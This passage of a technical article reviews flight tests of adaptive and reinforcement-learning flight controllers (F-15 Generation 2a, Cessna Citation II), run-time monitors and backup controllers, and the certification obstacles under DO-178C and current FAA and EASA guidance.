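The new inputs needed a higher learning rate to adapt equally fast, which risked instability in hard manoeuvres. The team therefore reduced the rate when the inputs were large:

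effective learning rate = G / (1 + r b²)

This is the form for a single input b, where G is the basic learning rate and r sets how strongly large inputs slow learning. With r = 1, an input of 1 halves the rate and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth. The simplest adaptive controllers tolerate less delay as the product of learning rate and squared input grows, and the formula counters this weakness.

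The new controller, Generation 2a, did better in flight than the second-generation controller or no adaptation. When pilots rolled from one bank angle to another with the left stabilator jammed at its normal position, the roll-rate error reached about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, and the second-generation controller was no better. With Generation 2a, the largest error was 7 degrees per second. The average rating for precise formation flying, where lower is better, was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the second generation and 3 with Generation 2a.

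The halved tracking error is stronger evidence than the ratings. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive pilot rating would need more data. The one-point difference between Generation 2a and no adaptation is also smaller than the two points that pilot A gained through practice alone. Because pilots cannot repeat their movements exactly, the team also compared average errors, and Generation 2a again performed best.

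Most of these comparison flights began straight and level at Mach 0.7 and about 6,100 metres, near the middle of the permitted envelope. The stabilator failures with published ratings were within 4 degrees of the normal position. A real stabilator could jam much further from that position, at a speed where the aircraft behaves differently, and the pilot would have no switch to undo the failure.

### Learning from scratch in a Cessna Citation

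Konatala and colleagues describe their Citation II tests as the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning for automatic flight control in this class of aircraft, which European rules treat as large aeroplanes. The controller contains no neural network. It updates a simple linear model of the aircraft's response a thousand times a second, using a method called recursive least squares. A quadratic function estimates the future penalty for tracking errors and control movements, and the controller chooses surface movements that keep this penalty low.

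The controller started each learning sequence without a model of the aircraft. In the first successful trial, the elevator moved in a preset pattern for 20 seconds so that the software could learn how the aircraft responded. The controller then trained for 40 seconds while following automatic pitch commands. Its parameters stayed fixed for the last 40 seconds, while it had to follow more commands. In later trials, the model and the controller kept learning throughout.

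The team had already changed the design after simulations showed that, at an altitude of 2,000 metres, the controller tracked commands less accurately at 85 metres per second than at 105. They varied one of the controller's settings with airspeed and air density, which made the errors more even. This is a form of gain scheduling, and it helped even though the controller was intended to learn the aircraft's behaviour itself.

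The team flew 36 trials in three campaigns and marked seven as failures:

| Campaign | Trials | Failures | What happened in the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Two learned models had reversed signs; one roll response oscillated; one flight drifted from level after learning |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | The aircraft drifted from level flight after too short a learning phase |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | The flaps moved to 40 degrees and back during learning |

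The reversed models are the most serious of these failures. A controller that has learned the wrong sign for a control surface moves it the wrong way, and in one trial the controller's commands were reversed. Nguyen's warning that incorrect learning is worse than none applies here. Konatala and colleagues do not say whether the simulations had shown this failure beforehand.

The results improved with experience. The first success with continuous learning came in August 2023, and 24 of the 26 trials from then on passed, including that one. But the team kept changing the controller and the test conditions, so these trials do not give a failure rate for a single design. Even 26 independent passes in a row would only have ruled out a failure probability above 11 percent. The pass mark was also lenient in places, since two trials passed despite an oscillating response.

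Roll responses were similar in repeated trials, some of them four months apart. The results were more consistent than the F-15's, but the test was easier. Automatic commands replaced a pilot's stick movements, and Konatala and colleagues explicitly excluded interaction between humans and the controller from their study, so the type of problem seen on the F-15 had little chance to appear.

The learned parameters also changed with the aircraft's configuration, most of all with the flaps at 40 degrees. This shows that the controller was adapting, but not that adaptation was necessary. The listed trials include no flap movement with the learning switched off, so some of the tolerance may have come from the basic feedback loop.

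The match between simulation and flight covers only a small part of the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes, since all 36 trials took place at speeds of 91 to 106 metres per second and altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 metres.

The team tested 11 of its 15 specifications. It did not test resistance to wind and turbulence, the speed and accuracy of the response, tolerance of engine failures, or handling qualities. Fault tolerance was the reason for developing the controller. Lowering the flaps or landing gear is a reasonable first substitute for a fault because it changes the aerodynamics, but the crew can choose when to do it and can reverse it.

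### Frozen networks and partly adaptive drones

Some better-known flights used neural networks that did not learn in the air. The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, flew mock dogfights in 2023 under the control of networks that developers had trained beforehand by reinforcement learning. The developers could revise the software between flights, but the networks did not change during a flight. Such flights test whether behaviour learned in a simulator carries over to a real aircraft, not whether a controller can learn safely after damage.

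Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology, combines the two approaches. Its developers trained a network beforehand, and in flight an adaptive rule changes only the coefficients that combine the network's outputs. They reported in 2022 that it had flown in winds of up to about 12 metres per second in a laboratory wind tunnel. Freezing most of the network reduces the number of parameters that adapt in flight, consistent with Nguyen's advice to use few of them. Laboratory drone tests also put no pilot at risk, so engineers can fly closer to the point of failure than NASA could with the F-15.

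## Could such a controller enter service without exhaustive testing?

Tests and proofs completed before a flight cannot yet cover everything a learning controller might do, so researchers have proposed gathering some of the evidence during the flight. Onboard software would monitor the network or the aircraft and intervene if something looked wrong. Engineers would then have to verify the monitor and a backup controller, neither of which has to learn.

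### An error bar on the network's correction

NASA's Confidence Tool estimates how far the network's correction might be from the right one. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes the result as an error bar that contains the correct value with a probability of more than 95 percent, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

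The tool uses Bayesian statistics. It treats each weight as uncertain and works with a probability distribution over the values the weight could have, given the data from which the network has learned. If the output is one weight times one input, then, leaving aside noise in the data,

standard deviation of the output = standard deviation of the weight × size of the input

The error bar extends about two standard deviations either way. In the earlier roll example, a weight of 6 and an input of 0.5 gave a correction of 3. If the weight's standard deviation is 0.4, the bar runs from 2.6 to 3.4. If the standard deviation rises to 4 after damage, the bar runs from about −1 to 7, so even the correction's sign is uncertain.

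With several weights, a full calculation also includes how their errors are related. For the two accelerometers that measure the same acceleration, for example, only the sum of the weights matters. The network may have a precise estimate of the sum but not of either weight, and the bar will be narrow as long as both sensors work. If one fails and reads zero, the errors no longer cancel and the bar widens at once. The tracking error gives no such warning in advance.

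Gupta and Schumann show three simulated F-15 runs in which the pilot issues a command after 1.5 seconds. On the healthy aircraft, the network's correction was small, and the bar widened during adaptation and then narrowed. In the other two runs, a control surface stuck at the moment of the command, and the bar became much wider. The more severe failure was close to the limit of stability, and the correction oscillated widely. When Gupta and colleagues simulated a canard failure at Mach 0.75, the bar also widened sharply after the failure, then narrowed as the pilot kept moving the stick and the network learned.

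These four runs show that the bar responds sensibly to failures, but not how often the correct value lies inside it or how wide it has to be before the software should disconnect the network. That threshold is difficult to choose because the bar is widest just after damage, when the aircraft may need the network most. A strict threshold would remove the correction before the network could learn, while a loose one would let a wrong correction through.

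A narrow bar also doesn't mean that the aircraft flies as it did before the damage. Gupta and colleagues fitted a simple model to the simulated pitch response. After damage, with the network fully trained, the natural frequency fell from 2.9 to 2.0 radians per second, and the apparent delay rose from 0.005 to 0.026 seconds. They regard these changes as modest, but the pilot would notice that the aircraft responded more slowly.

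### Unfamiliar data and unsettled learning

In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues propose two other monitors. They tested both on a simulator of the first-generation F-15 system, in which a network refines estimates of the aircraft's parameters.

One is a novelty detector, which checks whether the data reaching the network resembles data from normal flight. The software takes a set of normal readings and calculates the smallest sphere that encloses them, with centre a and radius R. It accepts a new reading z if

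|z − a|² ≤ R²

Because a plain sphere would fit most flight data badly, the software measures distances after a mathematical transformation, which lets the boundary follow an irregular shape in the original readings. The method's main advantage is that it needs no examples of failures, so engineers don't have to foresee the damage.

Liu and colleagues calculated the boundary from 800 readings taken over 40 seconds of normal flight. They then simulated two ten-second flights, each with a failure halfway through. In one, the left stabilator stuck at 3 degrees; in the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. The detector's novelty score rose after both failures, but more after the aileron failure.

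The false-alarm rate matters as much as detection, and these tests provide little evidence about it. At 20 readings per second, a detector allowed one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours can misclassify only about one in 72 million normal readings. To support that rate with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need 3,000 hours of normal flight without an alarm. Forty seconds of flying can't include every normal speed, altitude and manoeuvre, so the detector might mistake a hard turn for a fault.

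Liu and colleagues also suggest using the detector to filter out unreliable data before it reaches the network. That makes sense for a faulty sensor, but after structural damage the network has to learn from the unfamiliar data. The filter would therefore need to distinguish sensor faults from structural damage.

Their other monitor tracks the learning by calculating four quantities similar to Lyapunov functions, each a different measure of how badly the network represents the incoming data. All four stayed low until the failures occurred, then jumped. They fell back towards zero within about 50 readings, or 2.5 seconds, with the stuck stabilator, but took longer with the broken aileron.

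The monitor calculates these quantities during a single flight, but it doesn't prove, as a Lyapunov proof would, that they can never grow. A value that has fallen over the last few seconds is a good sign, but it could still rise. It also describes the network rather than the aircraft. In the scalar example from the stability proof, the error disappeared while the gain was still wrong.

The monitors may be more useful in tests before deployment than in flight. Gupta and Schumann intend their tool for both, and testers could record the width of the error bar and the settling time in every Monte Carlo run. A guided search needs a measure of how close a passing run came to failure, and these two are reasonable candidates for a learning controller.

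### Handing control to a backup

A warning helps only if something can act on it. Run-time assurance combines a monitor with a simpler controller that engineers have already verified. Hobbs and colleagues describe it for a network trained beforehand, in a plan for a hypothetical formation flight, but the arrangement is the same for one that learns:

1. The learning controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft.
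3. If the backup could still recover the aircraft from there, the command goes to the control surfaces unchanged.
4. If not, the backup takes over.
5. The learning controller gets control back when the aircraft is safely away from the limit. In a latched design, the backup stays in control for longer, until the aircraft meets a further set of conditions.

A filtering design keeps the controller but sends the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed. To decide what is safe, engineers define a margin that is positive inside the limits and require it to shrink no faster than some multiple of its own size. With a multiple of 2 per second, a margin of 10 degrees may shrink by up to 20 degrees per second, but a margin of 1 degree by only 2 degrees per second. The aircraft can therefore approach the limit, but only more slowly as it gets closer.

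All these designs depend on the backup taking over while it can still recover the aircraft. Suppose the bank angle must not exceed 60 degrees, the aircraft is rolling at 30 degrees per second, and the backup can slow the roll by 15 degrees per second every second. It needs two seconds to stop the roll, during which the aircraft rolls another 30 degrees. The backup therefore has to take over by the time the bank angle reaches 30 degrees. If it took over at 50 degrees, the aircraft would still be within the limit at that moment but would reach 80 degrees before the roll stopped.

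If the monitor reacts slowly, the switch has to begin at a smaller bank angle. Suppose it takes a tenth of a second to react, and a faulty network spends that time accelerating the roll at the same 15 degrees per second squared. The latest safe bank angle then falls from 30 to about 24 degrees. The first monitor on the F-15 acted too late in this way.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) work out how far ahead a monitor must look. Suppose it checks the system every 0.05 seconds and the backup needs two seconds. Each check must finish before the next starts, and its result must stay valid until the next result is ready, so the monitor must look ahead by the backup's two seconds plus two checking intervals, or 2.1 seconds.

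Their monitor calculates the region the system could reach in that time and verifies a safety certificate only there. This can save a lot of computation. A grid with ten steps in each of six dimensions has a million points, while a single path through it crosses only about ten of them. The actual saving is smaller, because the monitor has to check a region around the possible paths. Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite rendezvous, not an aircraft. Their guarantee holds only if the calculated region contains every state the system could reach, which may no longer be true after damage.

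### When the backup is no longer adequate

In the bank-angle example, the monitor relied on the backup's ability to slow the roll by 15 degrees per second every second. If damage halves that ability, the aircraft will bank another 60 degrees before it stops rolling, so a monitor that still switches at 30 degrees will let the bank angle reach 90. If the damage also rolls the aircraft more strongly than the remaining controls can oppose, the backup can't recover it from any bank angle.

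Engineers could design the monitor for a damaged aircraft with half the normal roll power. It would then have to intervene in every roll at 30 degrees per second as soon as the wings passed level, which pilots of an undamaged aircraft would find intolerable. Alternatively, the monitor could estimate the remaining roll power in flight, but engineers would then have to verify the monitor's own learning algorithm.

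The backup is good enough for some failures. The F-15's conventional controller flew acceptably with a stabilator jammed within 4 degrees of its normal position, and the second-generation network brought no consistent benefit in those tests. The difficult cases are those where only the learning controller can save the aircraft. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, accept that there may be no backup for direct adaptation. The case for such a controller might then rest entirely on analysis done before it enters service.

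John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, is more sceptical. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, he considers it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage, since any part of any flight surface might come off cleanly or be left flapping. One option is to use a conventional controller on the healthy aircraft and switch to the adaptive one after damage. He thinks nobody could certify an automatic switch and that pilots would never use a manual one.

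The switch worries Rushby because recovery systems can cause accidents themselves. *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* gives the example of an American Airlines Airbus A300 in May 1997. Its pilots were recovering from a major upset when the electronics measured a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second. The designers had considered such a rate implausible, so the system treated it as a fault and reset itself. The roll was real, and the reset left the pilots without their instruments during the recovery. A monitor for an adaptive controller would also have to recognise extreme but genuine readings. *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008) therefore requires such systems to work when needed and to introduce no new malfunctions.

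Rushby's doubts about automatic switching apply less strongly when the switch goes the other way, from the adaptive controller to a conventional one on a healthy aircraft. The backup's abilities are known in that case, and the monitor can use them to set its limits. He finds this arrangement attractive because it could improve efficiency and reduce the number of gain schedules, since an aircraft may need as many as 30. The conventional controllers would only have to be safe, so engineers could develop fewer and cruder ones.

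A monitor with a backup controller could also replace the 3 billion hours of simulated healthy flight that random testing would take. Engineers would instead have to show that the monitor always acts in time and that the backup always recovers the aircraft. Both are fixed software on an aircraft whose dynamics are well known, so engineers can verify them with the methods used for conventional controllers.

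This arrangement is much less helpful for saving damaged aircraft, which was the original purpose of the F-15 programme. Rushby suggests letting the crew switch off the protection in a desperate situation, but he also questions whether such situations justify adaptive control at all. Supporters of adaptive control often cite the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics near Sioux City and the Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder swung to its limit. In both cases, he would rather have a better-designed aircraft. That is a fair answer for faults a designer can remove, but not for damage caused by a collision or a missile.

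### What developers have to show under DO-178C

A manufacturer also has to show that the software is acceptable, usually by following the guidance in DO-178C. It can use another method if it convinces the authority that the method is as good.

Under DO-178C, developers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then detailed ones, then source code, and finally the program that runs on the aircraft. At each step, they check that the result matches the previous step and contains no unrequested functions. They then test the program with normal and abnormal inputs. They must also show that the tests cover every requirement and, for the most critical software, every statement and decision in the code.

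The process establishes that the software meets its requirements, but relies on a separate system-level process to make those requirements correct. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) identifies the main difficulty as the underlying assumption that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before the system operates.

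Wilkinson and colleagues, from Honeywell and NASA, went through the objectives of DO-178C one by one for an example of an adaptive flight controller. The FAA sponsored their study but does not treat it as policy. They found several objectives no harder than usual, such as building the final program from its source code. Others were much harder:

| What developers have to show | Why learning makes it harder |
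|---|---|
| The requirements describe all of the software's behaviour | The behaviour depends on what the controller has learned |
| Each test has a correct expected result | The result depends on the weights at that moment |
| The tests cover normal and abnormal conditions | Every condition can occur with many different weights |
| The tests exercise all of the code | The same code behaves differently with other weights |
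| The program always finishes in time and has enough memory | The worst case may depend on the learned values |

Rushby goes further on the first point and calls the requirements for a fully adaptive system intentionally incomplete, since the system learns some of its behaviour in flight. This is true of the weights. Developers can still specify the response they want from the aircraft, as NASA did with its "shall statements" for the F-15, but they can't break such a requirement down into a complete description of what each part of the software will do.

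Deciding which weights to test is harder than working out the expected results, because a tester who sets both the weights and the inputs can calculate the correct output.

The usual measures of testing, such as code coverage, fit this kind of controller poorly. The F-15's learning rule is a short formula that the computer applies to each weight in turn, so a few tests can run all of its code. Those tests would satisfy the coverage measure but leave almost every combination of weights untried.

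The verification plan, which sets out how developers will check each requirement, would therefore have to rely less on ordinary tests. Wilkinson and colleagues expect more use of simulation, analysis and formal proof. They list Monte Carlo simulation as one way to show that the program meets its requirements and to fill gaps in test coverage. So a simulation campaign could count towards certification, as Jacklin had argued, but nobody has settled how large or varied it must be.

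In ordinary software testing, engineers divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program treats the same way, and test a few values from each. If a program handles all altitudes below 3,000 metres identically, engineers don't need to test it at every metre. Wilkinson and colleagues knew of no way to divide a network's learned values into such classes. They also knew of no way to measure how much of the learned state space a test campaign has covered, and without these methods the number of runs has to be negotiated.

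Wilkinson and colleagues recommend formal methods to fill the gap left by testing, because a proof can cover a whole range of weights. The most complete proofs for adaptive flight controllers so far cover only one weight or constant inputs, so formal methods are still more a research programme than a solution. Wilkinson and colleagues admit that some of the necessary tools do not exist yet.

The example controller also avoids part of the problem because it must keep its parameters within ranges that guarantee stability, and it applies what it has learned only when the pilot or a fault detector triggers the change. But after severe damage, as in the earlier pitch example, those ranges may not contain a setting that can save the aircraft.

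According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the US regulations for transport airplanes do not mention gain or phase margins. In this respect, the rules are more favourable than Jacklin's complaint about stability margins suggests. They require behaviour that engineers can demonstrate in simulation and flight, such as heavy damping of certain short oscillations. An adaptive controller can pass such a test, although the result applies only to the weights it had at the time.

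### Arguing for safety directly

Rushby's alternative is a safety case. DO-178C specifies the evidence but leaves the reasoning behind it mostly unstated. In a safety case, the developer presents a claim, the evidence and the argument connecting them, and the authority judges all three. For a learning controller, the claim might be that adaptation never endangers a healthy aircraft. The argument could rest on the monitor, the backup and limits on the network's commands, each with its own evidence.

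This approach focuses on hazards rather than whether the network has learned the "correct" weights, which often have no unique values. Rushby thinks it suits fast-moving fields, where there is too little experience to write a good standard. It also fits current procedure, because manufacturers already propose their own means of compliance to the authority.

The obvious objection, which Rushby accepts, is that a long argument can look convincing and still contain a mistake. He therefore wants software to check the logic. His worked example is a pair of computers that calculate the same command, with a checker that raises an alarm if they disagree. A model checker searched for ways in which the pair could send a wrong command without an alarm, and found three:

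- Both computers fail and produce the same wrong answer.
- They receive different inputs but still produce the same answer.
- They receive the same input, and it is wrong.

Once Rushby added assumptions that ruled these out, the tool proved that the pair either raises an alarm or sends the right command. Engineers then know which assumptions they have to justify with evidence or monitor in flight. Rushby's example doesn't include an adaptive controller, which he left to later work. The tool can check only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and for a damaged aircraft the assumptions are the weak part.

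Rushby also hopes that simple monitors can support stronger reliability claims. A monitor may be simple enough for engineers to be, say, 99.9 percent sure that it contains no faults. If a separate channel fails once in 1,000 demands, then in a suitable design the two together fail at most about once in a million. This avoids the independence problem that Butler and Finelli found with multiple program versions, because the monitor's number is the chance that it contains a fault rather than a failure rate.

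The multiplication does not account for a monitor that acts when it shouldn't. Rushby notes that if the monitor can trigger a switch to adaptive control, the chance that it is perfect becomes the dominant factor. A false alarm can switch a healthy aircraft into a mode it does not need, however reliable the other channel is.

### The regulators' position in late 2026

Regulators' recent work focuses on networks that no longer change. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance treats "learned" AI, which is trained beforehand and then stays unchanged, and "learning" AI, which continues to change in use, as different assurance problems. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so a manufacturer cannot use it to show compliance.

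The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and excludes models that keep learning in operation. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The industry standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for certifying aviation products that contain machine learning. They also started with models that stay fixed in operation.

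Leaving out online learning is a reasonable way to begin, since engineers can at least test the function that will fly if the network is frozen. But it means these documents offer little direct help with a controller like the F-15's. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the FAA and EASA are still developing their guidance and that AI in commercial aviation is still limited to supporting roles. According to the article, even retraining a model on the ground raises new certification questions.

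No rule described here forbids an adaptive controller. A manufacturer could propose one and try to agree with the authority on what evidence is needed. The authority can set conditions specific to the project, using an issue paper at the FAA or a certification review item at EASA. A safety case with run-time assurance could plausibly support the proposal, particularly if the controller only makes small adjustments on an aircraft without faults or damage.

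No manufacturer appears to have completed the process. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no commercial aircraft had used adaptive controllers of the kind they studied, although some military projects had. Nguyen found none certified in 2018, and Konatala and colleagues found none in 2024. There is no sign that any authority has since approved a flight controller that learns in operation.
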